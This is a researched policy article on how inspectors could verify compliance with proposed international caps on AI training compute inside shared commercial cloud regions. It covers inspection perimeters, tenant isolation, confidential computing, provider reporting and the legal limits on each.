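# Inspecting multi-tenant cloud regions without exposing other customers' data

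## What inspectors would look for in a shared cloud region

Some proposals for international AI agreements would cap the computation used to train a single model and let inspectors visit a data centre at short notice when one country suspects another of breaking the cap. If one company uses the whole building for its own work, such a visit is similar to a factory inspection. A commercial cloud region is harder to inspect because the provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, sells the same halls, networks and storage to many customers at once, most of whom have no connection to the suspected breach. Inspectors who copy the wrong disk may take a hospital's patient records. No AI treaty that provides for such visits is known to be in force, so the only descriptions of how they would work come from proposals.

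### Regions, zones and tenants

A cloud region is a provider's group of data centres in one area, which customers buy as one location. The provider divides it into availability zones, each with one or more data centres and its own power and networking, so that a fire or a failed substation in one zone leaves the others working. A tenant is a customer whose work runs on this shared infrastructure. A bank, a video service and an AI company may all be tenants of one zone at the same time.

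AI companies rent accelerators, which are chips, such as GPUs, built for the arithmetic of AI training and use. A typical training server holds eight. During training, software passes data through the model, measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), repeating this many thousands of times. A large run spreads every step across thousands of accelerators, which must exchange partial results before the next step can begin, so it needs a fast network between servers. The software also periodically saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, so that a crash loses only hours of work, not months. Inspectors could look for signs of a run on the machines, network or disks, but other tenants' data may be in all three places too.

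Tenants rarely choose their machines. A tenant asks for a number of servers of a certain type, and the provider's control software checks that the account may have them, finds free ones, starts the tenant's software there and joins the servers into a private virtual network that looks like the tenant's own cluster. The provider's placement record lists the machines assigned to each account, with start and end times. Assignments change as servers fail and tenants grow or shrink, so a run that lasts for months may finish on different machines from those it started on. Racks aren't labelled by tenant, so to find where a suspect workload (the computation that the inspection request alleges breaks the agreement) ran, an inspector needs the placement record before almost anything else. The provider writes and keeps that record, and may itself be under suspicion.

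The number of other customers an inspection disturbs depends on what the inspected tenant has rented. In the public cloud, tenants share machines or at least networks. Two tenants may have virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, on the same physical server. A tenant with a large AI job will more often rent whole servers and share only the switches, storage and power supply. A tenant may also rent an entire cluster, often for a year or more. The provider still owns and repairs the cluster, but only one tenant uses it, so inspectors could in principle treat it almost as a separate site, apart from any storage and outside links it shares with the rest of the zone.

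In colocation, tenants bring their own equipment and lock it in cages, and the operator supplies space, power, cooling and guards. The operator has no control software on those machines and therefore no placement record, only a lease, a floor plan, a door log and electricity meter readings. An inspector can still find the right cage. But its tenant may be a smaller cloud company with tenants of its own, in which case the inspector faces the same problems inside the cage as in a shared cloud region.

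### What an inspection would have to establish

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a place where one party to an agreement suspects another of a violation. Routine inspections, by contrast, cover sites that a state has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons worldwide, has rules for challenge inspections, including how to settle the perimeter within which inspectors may seek access.

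The inspected state is the one where the inspection takes place, which need not be the home of the provider or the suspected tenant. For example, Chinese organisations can rent computing power in data centres outside China, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict their access to advanced chips there, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspecting one of those data centres could involve the laws and secrets of three countries, not counting those of the other tenants.

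Satellites and intelligence services can show how much another state is investing in chips and power. But Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such methods are of limited use for finding out what the chips compute, since no state has reliable, detailed knowledge of another state's computations. Inspectors therefore need the inspected side to cooperate, which creates what they call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that demonstrates compliance may also make a state less secure. They rate rules on data-centre computation as not verifiable today, but as verifiable after about five years of serious effort, much of which would go into building and installing special verification hardware. Their analysis concerns states that weigh the security risk for themselves, but in a shared region part of the risk falls on tenants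 who have no connection to the suspected activity and never agreed to bear it.

Inspectors would need different information depending on the rule they were enforcing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI far more capable than people, proposes a cap on the computation used to train AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the thresholds in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations,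 which is above the proposed limit. To enforce the agreement, inspectors would have to establish the total number of operations used in a training run.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a weaker agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any run above a set size, and only undeclared or unmonitored runs would be violations. The total would matter less under this agreement, and inspectors would mostly check the work in the building against a list of declarations.

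Under both rules, inspectors would first have to show that the suspect workload was training. Article II of MIRI's draft treaty defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning a finished model and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Using a finished model to answer questions does not count, because it changes no parameters, but the same accelerators can do both kinds of work.

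Inspectors may need far more access to rule out a violation than to confirm one. They can confirm a violation with good evidence about a single tenant, but to conclude that nobody in the zone ran a forbidden job, they have to account for nearly all of the accelerators, most of which are rented by uninvolved customers.

### The inspection article in MIRI's draft

*Article X* of MIRI's draft treaty sets out the legal procedure for a challenge inspection. The process begins with "credible information about dangerous AI activities", which may come from a member state or from a whistleblower, such as a data-centre employee, contractor or supplier. The treaty's Executive Council considers the information, and a majority of the council must approve the inspection. In the scheme that Scher and colleagues describe, the council starts with only the United States and China. Both would have to agree,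 so either country could block an inspection on its own soil until the council grew.

Once the treaty's agency calls the inspection, the inspected state has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. This suits a factory, where evidence leaves through the gate. In a data centre, an operator can send evidence out over the network or delete it. *Article X* has no express provision for network traffic or for preserving records during the wait. People and vehicles leaving a commercial region may well also be carrying another tenant's disks.

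Both the inspected party and the party that called for the inspection must approve the inspectors. The article allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory, though the council can change this limit by majority vote. Such limits are political. In early 1963, as War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed the inspections. Twenty is generous by comparison, but in a country with many large data centres, most could still go unvisited in any year.

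*Article X* has one sentence on how inspectors must handle secrets. It requires them to take "absolute care" to protect the inspected state's sensitive information, and to pass to the council only what is pertinent to the treaty. This duty is strong but leaves a shared site almost unregulated. It covers the inspected state's information, but an uninvolved tenant may be a foreign company. It limits what inspectors pass on, but not what they may see or copy in the hall. Another paragraph protects commercial and industrial secrets, but it binds the office that collects intelligence for the agency, not the inspectors. The article sets out no procedure for a building where the suspect's machines stand among other people's.

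Scher and colleagues do not expect their draft agreement to be adopted soon. They write that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they list leaks of sensitive information through verification among its drawbacks. By December 2026 the United States and China had held a first dialogue on AI, set a second for 27 November and agreed to open a channel for serious AI incidents, as UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the two countries' leaders had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, though no written statement included this. That understanding does not cover training limits or inspections.

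### An invented zone

A hypothetical availability zone illustrates the difficulty. It has 40,000 Nvidia H100-class accelerators, in 5,000 servers of eight, and 200 tenants. The average tenant therefore has 200 accelerators, or 25 servers.

*Article II* gives the H100's speed as 990 TFLOP/s, or 990 trillion operations a second, in a 16-bit number format common in AI. Real training runs do not reach the full speed, because accelerators wait for data and for one another. Assume 40% utilisation. One accelerator then completes

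990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.43 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour,

and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 70 million accelerator-hours. The table gives the time for runs of different sizes, with their standing under MIRI's thresholds.

| Size of run (operations) | Accelerators | Share of the zone | Duration | Standing under the MIRI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 20,000 | 50% | 146 days | 100 times the limit |
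| 10²⁴ | 800 | 2% | about 36 days | exactly at the limit |
| 10²² | 8 (one server) | 0.02% | about 36 days | where approval and monitoring begin |

The largest of these runs would be hard to hide from inspectors with a floor plan and electricity readings, because it takes half the zone for almost five months. They would mostly need to find out whose it was and whether it was training. The run of 10²⁴ operations would be harder to detect, because it occupies only 100 of the 5,000 servers and its tenant is only four times the size of the average tenant. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 39,200 of the 40,000 accelerators over the run's 36 days.

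Even a complete and accurate placement record would not settle a case so close to the limit. At 30% utilisation, the same 800 accelerators would carry out 0.75 × 10²⁴ operations in the same time, and at 50% they would carry out 1.25 × 10²⁴. The first run would be legal with approval and the second would break the treaty, but the record would list the same machines and hours for both.

A run could also end before inspectors arrive. A tenant with 20,000 accelerators could finish 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours, quite possibly before the Executive Council had voted. Inspectors would then find the machines doing something else, perhaps for another tenant, and would have to work from records and stored checkpoints.

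The training runs that inspectors are looking for also get smaller over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 800 accelerators 36 days to train this year would need about 267 accelerators for 36 days next year, not far from the average tenant's 200. The drafters expect to adjust the thresholds over time, and each time they lowered them, inspectors would have to examine more ordinary tenants.

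MIRI's full agreement would allow more than 16 H100s' worth of connected or co-located chips only in monitored facilities, at first with continuing physical access for inspectors, so it would not rely on surprise visits alone. *Article II* counts all chips in one place together, whoever uses them, so the entire hypothetical zone would be monitored, including chips used by uninvolved tenants. A more modest agreement would rely more on challenge inspections. Under either agreement, someone would have to decide what happens to the other 199 tenants when inspectors have a question about one.

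Some would have the provider report on the suspect tenant, because it already holds the placement records and inspectors would not need to enter the data halls. Supporters of managed access would admit inspectors but let the inspected side shield unrelated secrets, provided that it answers the inspectors' concern by other means. Advocates of sealed evidence would replace visual inspection with devices and cryptographic records that give inspectors an agreed answer without revealing the underlying data. Others would keep large AI runs out of shared halls, so that inspectors could enter a site that no other customers use.

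## Why tenant isolation makes a perimeter hard to draw

Arms control already has rules for drawing a perimeter around a suspected site. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the state that asks for a challenge inspection mark a requested perimeter on a site diagram tied to geographic coordinates. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security enclosure, such as a fence. If it breaks either rule, the inspectors redraw it. The rules were written for chemical plants, and no AI agreement is known to have adopted them, but they are a natural starting point for drafting one.

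### Chemical-plant rules at a data centre

If the inspected state rejects the requested perimeter, it has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport, to propose an alternative. The alternative must contain the whole of the requested perimeter and should normally run close to the surrounding security barrier, if there is one. The state must bring the inspectors to the alternative perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival at the point of entry. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach it, the alternative becomes the final perimeter, the boundary within which inspectors may seek access. Access must begin within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry.

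Under the 10-metre rule, the smallest lawful perimeter at a data centre is the whole building. The requesting state cannot ask for one hall, one cage or one row of racks, so every tenant in the building is inside the perimeter. Negotiation can't make the perimeter smaller than the one the requesting state drew. If the building stands on a fenced campus, the inspected state can propose the fence as the perimeter, which would also include the tenants of the neighbouring buildings.

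Widening the perimeter at a chemical plant mostly adds land and sheds, but at a commercial data centre it adds bystander tenants, who have no connection to the suspected activity. Inspectors don't automatically get to see those tenants' machines, because under managed access the two sides negotiate access inside the perimeter, though every bystander's equipment becomes part of that negotiation. A state with something to hide might even prefer a wider perimeter, since each extra bystander gives it another legitimate reason to refuse access.

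Exit monitoring also works poorly at data centres. No later than 12 hours after the inspectors reach the point of entry, the inspected state must start recording every land, air and water vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they log, photograph and film the traffic themselves from a band up to 50 metres wide. Subject to managed access, they may inspect departing vehicles other than personal passenger cars, but they may not search people, so an employee could walk out with a drive in a pocket. MIRI's draft treaty would let officials inspect people as well.

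The larger gap is the optical fibre. Suppose that a checkpoint takes up 10 terabytes. Over one link of 100 gigabits a second it needs

10 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹¹ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes, to leave the building. Part X allows sensors as an extra form of exit monitoring if both sides agree, and a traffic meter on the fibre might qualify. On a shared link, though, the meter would count every tenant's traffic. Disconnecting the link would interrupt the bystanders' services, and Part X forbids exit monitoring that unreasonably hampers the normal operation of the site.

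Inspectors at the perimeter of a chemical plant may also take air, soil and effluent samples, because the plant tends to leave traces of what it makes. A data centre gives off heat and noise, which carry no chemical signature of the work inside.

### Finding the right building

The requesting state needs coordinates, but its source may know only the name of an availability zone. In the oldest regions of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that name may not identify a place. For accounts created before November 2025, AWS matched zone names to physical zones separately for each account, so two whistleblowers who both report "us-east-1a" could mean different buildings. Newer accounts all get the same matching. AWS also gives each physical zone a fixed identifier, such as "use1-az1", which means the same place for everyone. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports Availability Zone ID across several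 EC2 APIs* (2025), customers can now use this identifier when they create servers and disks.

Microsoft Azure has the same complication. According to Microsoft's *What are availability zones?*, Azure sets which physical zone each zone number refers to when a customer opens a subscription, and this mapping may differ between subscriptions. Customers can look up their own mapping. Inspectors would need to get the mapping for the suspect's subscription from either the suspect or Microsoft.

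Even a fixed zone identifier may not point to a single building, because a zone can contain several data centres. Google Cloud's *Geography and regions* describes zones as "logical abstractions" of physical resources and lists four regions (Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal) where three zones share one or two data centres, though Google is expanding them. A perimeter around one of these buildings could enclose tenants from more than one zone. Google also leases some of its data centres from other companies, which may have other customers on the same site.

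A region can also extend far beyond the place in its name. AWS lists a zone in Maryland, due in 2026, as part of its Virginia region. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* describes special zones that have large numbers of accelerators and are located away from the rest of their region. One in Lincoln, Nebraska, belongs to a region centred on Council Bluffs, Iowa, and another in Austin belongs to the Dallas region. According to Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones*, such zones are typically within a 5-millisecond radius of the standard ones. Light travels roughly 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so the distance could be hundreds of kilometres.

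Google limits ordinary servers in its AI zones, so a perimeter there would include fewer customers such as hospitals and banks. But Google advises customers to keep training datasets and checkpoints in the standard zones and to use the storage beside the chips for fast, temporary copies. A perimeter around the accelerators in Nebraska could therefore miss checkpoints stored in Iowa.

### What a wall captures at each layer

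Tenant isolation is the hardware, software and encryption that stop one tenant, and often the provider, from reading another tenant's data. It works at several layers of the cloud, and its boundaries rarely match the walls of a building.

The lowest layer is the server, which software called a hypervisor divides into virtual machines, keeping each tenant's memory separate. A perimeter around a server covers the computation running there now, and may also take in another tenant's, but it doesn't cover what ran there last month. Virtual machines can also move. Google Cloud moves many of them to other hosts in the same zone during maintenance, without the customer doing anything, and a customer can let Google pick the zone. Large training runs are easier to draw a perimeter around than most cloud work, because Google offers GPUs only in certain zones and tenants with big jobs tend to rent whole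 servers.

Those servers send their traffic through switches that other tenants also use. Software keeps the traffic in separate virtual networks, so two tenants can share a cable without being able to reach each other. A perimeter around the building includes the switches, but a recording made at one of them could contain any tenant's data. The perimeter also leaves out whatever is at the far end of the links that leave the building. Microsoft's zones are typically several kilometres apart, and the company aims for a round trip of less than about two milliseconds between them.

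A single training run could use such links to span several sites, so a perimeter around one building would hold only part of the run, and that part might look harmless. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. They worry about runs spread over small or medium groups of chips, with 5,000 as their example. Without restrictions, they think large runs would probably stay in a few big data centres, but a ban would give violators a reason to spread out. This is one reason they give for tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

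Storage is even more scattered. When a tenant saves a checkpoint, the storage system commonly cuts the file into pieces and spreads them, with spare copies or recovery data, over many drives that also hold pieces of other tenants' files. Google Cloud's virtual disks depend on Colossus, a storage system that serves a whole cluster of machines. Some Microsoft services copy data across several zones, and Microsoft chooses the zones for most of these services. An inspector who pulled one drive from a rack would probably get fragments of many tenants' files but no complete checkpoint. A perimeter around the building captures many fragments but may miss some of the relevant pieces or copies.

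The provider's management systems are separate from the machines they control, and some are in other countries. Google describes its management plane as global and lists eleven regions, from Chile to Singapore, where its global internal services can run or keep copies. All its cloud products rely on common services for identity, logging and metadata. A perimeter may therefore include every server in a building but miss the placement record, and the inspected state may have no legal power where the provider keeps that record.

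Encryption keys can be even further away. Providers encrypt stored data, but some tenants keep the keys themselves. Google's external key service, Cloud EKM, fetches them from systems that the customer controls, which may be in a different country from the data. The perimeter then contains the encrypted data but not the key. If the suspect tenant withdrew the key during the 108 hours before access, both the inspectors and the provider could be unable to read the checkpoints.

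### Servers that the provider cannot read

Even if the inspectors have found the right server and the provider is willing to help, the provider may be unable to show them what the server is doing.

AWS runs the servers it rents out on the Nitro System, which combines the company's own hardware with a deliberately minimal hypervisor. AWS states that Nitro has no mechanism for any person or system to log in to the host machine, read the memory of a customer's server or open customer data on encrypted disks. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none of them gives access to customer data. As a result, when a rare fault appears, AWS engineers can't examine it on the live machine and have to reproduce it on separate test hardware together with the customer. The same restrictions would prevent AWS from looking inside a live machine for an inspector.

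*Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes an outside review of part of this claim, which AWS commissioned from NCC Group, a British security consultancy, in the last quarter of 2022. NCC Group studied the architecture and AWS's specific claims about the administrative commands. AWS quotes its finding that, "as a matter of design", Nitro had no gaps that would compromise those claims. This is decent evidence about the design, but it doesn't establish that every server in a particular hall matches it. Inspectors who suspected the provider as well as the tenant would want to know that, and they couldn't rely on the provider's assurance that it cannot see customers' data, because a dishonest provider would say the same.

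AWS has also strengthened the barrier between tenants. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS servers with the Graviton5 processor include the Nitro Isolation Engine, software that isolates virtual machines from one another, and that AWS has proved this isolation mathematically. Mulligan, Mure and colleagues explain that AWS uses proofs because testing cannot check every path a program might take. The proofs depend on the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) working correctly. Graviton5 is also a general-purpose processor, so the result doesn't cover the GPU servers on which a tenant would train a large model. Still, providers are working to remove the kind of opening that an inspector might hope to use.

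Confidential computing builds the barrier into the processor itself. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes running the work inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, support this themselves. The chip receives encrypted data, decrypts it only in its private memory, and encrypts the results before sending them out. According to Nvidia's *Confidential Computing for AI*, even administrators with full system privileges cannot reach the data or the model inside. A separate service releases the decryption keys only after the hardware has supplied signed proof of the software it is running. Some treaty proposals would use this technique to provide evidence.

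Confidential mode may also remove less intrusive signals. While it is on, the accelerator disables debugging tools and performance counters, which record how hard different parts of the chip are working, because an attacker could use them to get around the barrier. Inspectors therefore could not read those counters to try to distinguish training a model from running a finished one.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud provider typically still has a control plane, the administrative interfaces through which it can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service. It usually also knows which account has which machines and for how long. So it may be able to tell inspectors that a tenant has used 800 accelerators for 36 days, but have no way to show whether the tenant was training a model on them.

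It is less certain how much of a real training run confidential computing would hide. Tenants have to choose it, and Google Cloud offers its confidential virtual machines only with certain machine types in specific zones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only the use of finished models. They treat the accelerator as a single device and leave out the fast connections between accelerators, which a large training run depends on. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Other customers therefore can't assume that encryption alone would protect them from government inspectors with physical access to the hardware.

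### Four perimeters for the hypothetical zone

The hypothetical zone from the previous section has 40,000 accelerators in 5,000 servers, and 200 tenants. Suppose it has four buildings of 10,000 accelerators, each with five halls of 2,000. Each hall has two network clusters, which are groups of servers joined by one fast network, with 1,000 accelerators per cluster. The suspect tenant rents 800 accelerators, or 100 servers, in one cluster. The other 199 tenants share the remaining 4,900 servers, an average of about 24.6 each.

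The number of bystanders inside a line depends on how the provider places its tenants. If it keeps each tenant's servers together, the number is roughly the bystander servers inside the line divided by 24.6. If it scatters them at random, the expected number of bystanders with at least one server inside is about

199 × (1 − (1 − s/4,900)²⁴·⁶),

where s is the number of bystander servers inside. For the hall, s is 150 and the result is about 106. Real providers would fall somewhere between the two, and nearer the first for AI tenants, whose servers need to be close to one another.

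| Perimeter | Accelerators inside | Bystanders, tenants kept together | Bystanders, tenants scattered | How a suspect workload could fall outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 10,000 | about 47 | practically all 199 | Part of the run, or its checkpoints, is in another building or zone |
| Hall | 2,000 | about 6 | about 106 | The tenant has more servers in the next hall |
| Network cluster | 1,000 | about 1 | about 24 | The run spans two clusters over slower links |
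| Customer account | 800 | 0 | 0 | The tenant divides the run among several accounts |

These figures count only tenants with accelerators inside the perimeter. Including tenants who store files or run ordinary servers in the same building would raise them.

Only the building satisfies the rules of Part X. A hall at least has walls and a door, so a treaty could name it as the perimeter if its drafters dropped the 10-metre rule. Otherwise the two sides would have to agree to limit access to the hall within a larger perimeter. Either approach could cut the number of bystanders from 47 to 6 in the tidy case, but halls are units of construction, and the provider may have no reason to keep a tenant's work inside one.

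A perimeter around the network cluster better fits a suspected training run, because a tenant has a strong reason to keep the run on one fast network. Inspectors could in principle trace this boundary by following cables, but they would miss the checkpoints if the storage servers were outside it.

An account has no physical edge, and it is the only one of the four perimeters that includes what the tenant has in other buildings, zones and storage systems. The zero in the table may be too low, because the suspect tenant may have customers of its own whose data is in the account. The account perimeter is also the easiest to evade through paperwork. A tenant could divide its 800 accelerators among four accounts under different company names, each with 200, the average for the zone.

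Checking both the cluster and the account would make evasion harder. Servers rented through four accounts still have to exchange training data, so inspectors could link them by their traffic within a cluster. They could also find a run spread over several clusters if it was all under one account. A tenant that split the run across both accounts and clusters could escape both checks, though training would probably be slower. None of the four perimeters would include a job that the tenant had stopped before the inspectors arrived and restarted from a checkpoint in another region.

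Inspectors can find the building on a map, the hall on a floor plan and, with patience, the cluster by tracing its cables. A perimeter around the account alone would affect the fewest other customers, but the account exists only in the provider's records, so inspectors can't draw that perimeter without the provider's help.

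## The case for letting the provider answer instead of inspectors

A provider could answer inspectors' questions from its own records, which would spare bystander tenants the risks of a visit.

### What providers and tenants stand to lose

No major cloud provider appears to have published a position on AI treaty inspections, but their rules for customers suggest what they would object to. AWS refuses to let customers tour its data centres because a tour "exposes a wide range of customers to physical access of a third party". It keeps the locations confidential and offers a digital tour and outside auditors' reports instead. AWS says that even employees need a business reason to enter and can access only certain parts of the building for a limited time. An approved employee has to apply on behalf of any outside visitor. The Register's *AWS CISO needs permission to visit his data centres* (2012)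 reported that the company's own head of information security needed a vice-president's permission to visit. These rules would keep out an inspector who arrives at short notice on behalf of a rival government.

Customers' data, such as patient records and bank transactions, is the most obvious thing to protect. An inspector risks exposing it by connecting to a machine, copying a disk or recording network traffic, but not by walking past a rack.

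An AI company's code and model weights (the model's trained parameters) are a more tempting target, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) judged data-centre security almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Inspectors from a rival state would already be inside the data centre, past its fence and guards.

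Customers' identities and the amount of computing they rent are also commercially sensitive. A competitor that learns an AI company has doubled its accelerators can guess the size and timing of that company's next model. A provider's report could do more commercial damage than an inspector's visit, because it would list names, machine counts and hours, which nobody can learn by looking at an unlabelled rack.

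Floor plans, cable routes and guard schedules would help a thief or saboteur regardless of what the tenants were computing. A leak from government or hospital workloads could also harm national security or patients. Heim and colleagues note that US arms-export rules require companies to keep arms-related data from foreign persons, and an international inspection team would include foreigners.

Bystander tenants have the best claim to object. They gave no cause for suspicion, they would gain nothing from the visit, and they might never learn that an inspector had copied their data. Nobody can undo a leak of patient records or model weights. The objection is much weaker when inspectors only count machines or read electricity meters, because neither activity exposes the data stored on the machines.

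### The legal duties behind the objection

Providers have made promises to customers that an inspection could break. In its customer agreement, AWS promises to take reasonable measures to help customers protect their content against accidental or unlawful access and disclosure. It also signs an addendum with customers who handle US health records. These promises don't rule out every inspection, because access under a ratified treaty and a law implementing it would not be unlawful. A provider that admitted inspectors voluntarily, without a legal order, would run a much greater risk of breaking its promises.

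European data-protection law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a cloud provider may generally handle the personal data that customers store with it only when the customer instructs it to, or when EU or national law requires it. Article 48 makes a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data enforceable only if the order rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state. An AI treaty could be such an agreement, but a treaty between only the United States and China would not qualify. Heim and colleagues point out that the GDPR protects people and places fewer limits on data about companies. A report that a company used 800 accelerators for 36 days would therefore raise fewer problems than a copy of its disks.

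Trade-secret law in the United States and the EU protects valuable information as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing a secret to inspectors under a duty of confidence does not necessarily end that protection, but a lawsuit does little to help once a foreign competitor has the weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality.

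The US Constitution also limits searches. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant when a business refuses them entry. Congress had to work within the same limits when it provided for chemical weapons inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Under the act, the government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence of wrongdoing at the site. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause and a specific description of the place to search and the things to seize. The convention allows for this, because Part X lets a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches when it grants access.

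Such a warrant would be awkward to write for a shared cloud. In the hypothetical zone, evidence against one tenant might justify a search of its 100 servers, but not of the other 4,900. A warrant could therefore help inspectors confirm a violation, but not rule one out across the zone. No US court appears to have tested the procedure, since no state is known to have called for a challenge inspection under the convention.

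An account's records are easier to get than its contents. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, US authorities can obtain many of a provider's customer records with a subpoena or court order, without the probable cause that a search warrant requires. At least in the United States, a treaty that relied on providers' reports would therefore meet less legal resistance than one that relied on searches.

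### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

Fear of exposing commercial secrets has already helped defeat one proposed inspection system. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and short-notice investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

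The US drug industry had campaigned against parts of the protocol for years through its trade association, PhRMA. Drug companies feared that visitors would learn about their production strains, growth conditions and equipment, or take away a sample containing a valuable organism. They also worried that the public would associate an inspected plant with germ warfare. The same fermenters can make a vaccine or a weapon, so a company might have to reveal its process to prove its innocence. PhRMA opposed routine visits and would accept only investigations of specific allegations, with strict protection for company secrets.

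Governments ran trial visits in the 1990s. British teams practised at drug and vaccine sites, and Canada and the Netherlands held a joint trial at a large vaccine plant. Visitors could generally check what a site was for while the host covered equipment and withheld sensitive records. This is evidence that companies can protect secrets during a visit, but the hosts were cooperative and had no weapons programme to hide, so the trials showed little about whether the same restrictions would let a violator escape detection.

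Confidentiality explains only part of why the United States rejected the protocol. Donald Mahley, the US negotiator, told the other delegations that the draft would put confidential business information at risk, but he also argued that it would not catch or deter cheats, would endanger national security information and would weaken export controls, and that no redrafting could fix it. The government also had its own reasons to dislike visits, because it had secret biodefence projects, which *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001. Britain and Germany, which also had large drug industries, were willing to keep working with the draft. Even if PhRMA had been satisfied, the Bush administration would probably have rejected the protocol. The industry's opposition still mattered, because it left the draft with few powerful defenders in Washington. Opposition from cloud providers could do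 the same to an AI treaty.

### What a provider could report

Heim and colleagues propose a system that would avoid most inspection visits. They compare cloud providers to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. A provider would do the same for customers who rent enough computing power to train the largest AI models, and could cut off those who broke the rules. The proposal mainly concerns domestic regulation, but an international agency could ask a provider for similar information.

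The provider would first list the hardware it rents out that can handle such training. It would collect data from known jobs on that hardware and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier to recognise each type of work. Customers who wanted the hardware would have to prove their identity and declare what they planned to run. The provider would then compare each declaration with its own technical data and follow up doubtful cases. The provider could report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which would limit what the government learns.

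Providers already have much of the necessary data. Heim and colleagues consider billing records of machines and hours used very difficult or impossible for the customer to falsify. Providers also monitor power use and traffic between servers to keep the service running, and some record how busy each accelerator is. Six commercial providers, interviewed between October 2023 and February 2024, told Heim and colleagues that they often used such data to understand their customers' workloads. The provider cannot see finer details, such as which data a customer trained on, without opening the customer's code or files.

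A provider may misclassify a job, but it can set an upper limit on a job's size without knowing what the job was. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The simplest version multiplies the number of accelerators by their maximum speed and the time the customer had them. In the hypothetical zone, the suspect tenant's 800 accelerators could have carried out at most about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 36 days. That is above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, so billing records alone can't clear the tenant. The average tenant has 200 accelerators, and even at full speed would need

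10²⁴ ÷ (200 × 990 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.05 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 58 days, to reach the limit. If the allegation covers a 36-day period, the provider can show from billing records that this tenant did not carry out the run alone, and it need not give inspectors the tenant's name. If the allegation covers a year, it can't.

The same tenant would need 16 years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Provider reporting therefore protects bystanders best when the limit is high. Heim and colleagues had the 10²⁶ limit in mind, at which only a handful of very large customers would need attention.

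### What became of the US rules

The US part of the proposal relied on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the location of very large computing clusters. It also directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

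Commerce had proposed the rule for cloud providers in January 2024. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that it also rested on an earlier order from Trump's first term, so the revocation did not remove its whole legal basis. Even so, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Providers would have had to verify all their foreign customers, however small. This would have affected many smaller companies as well as the largest providers. Most members of the trade group i2Coalition are small or medium-sized businesses, according to its response to the proposal, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Heim and colleagues report criticism that the broad identity checks would harm privacy and US competitiveness without doing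 much against cyberattacks. They would instead check only customers with enough computing power for the largest models.

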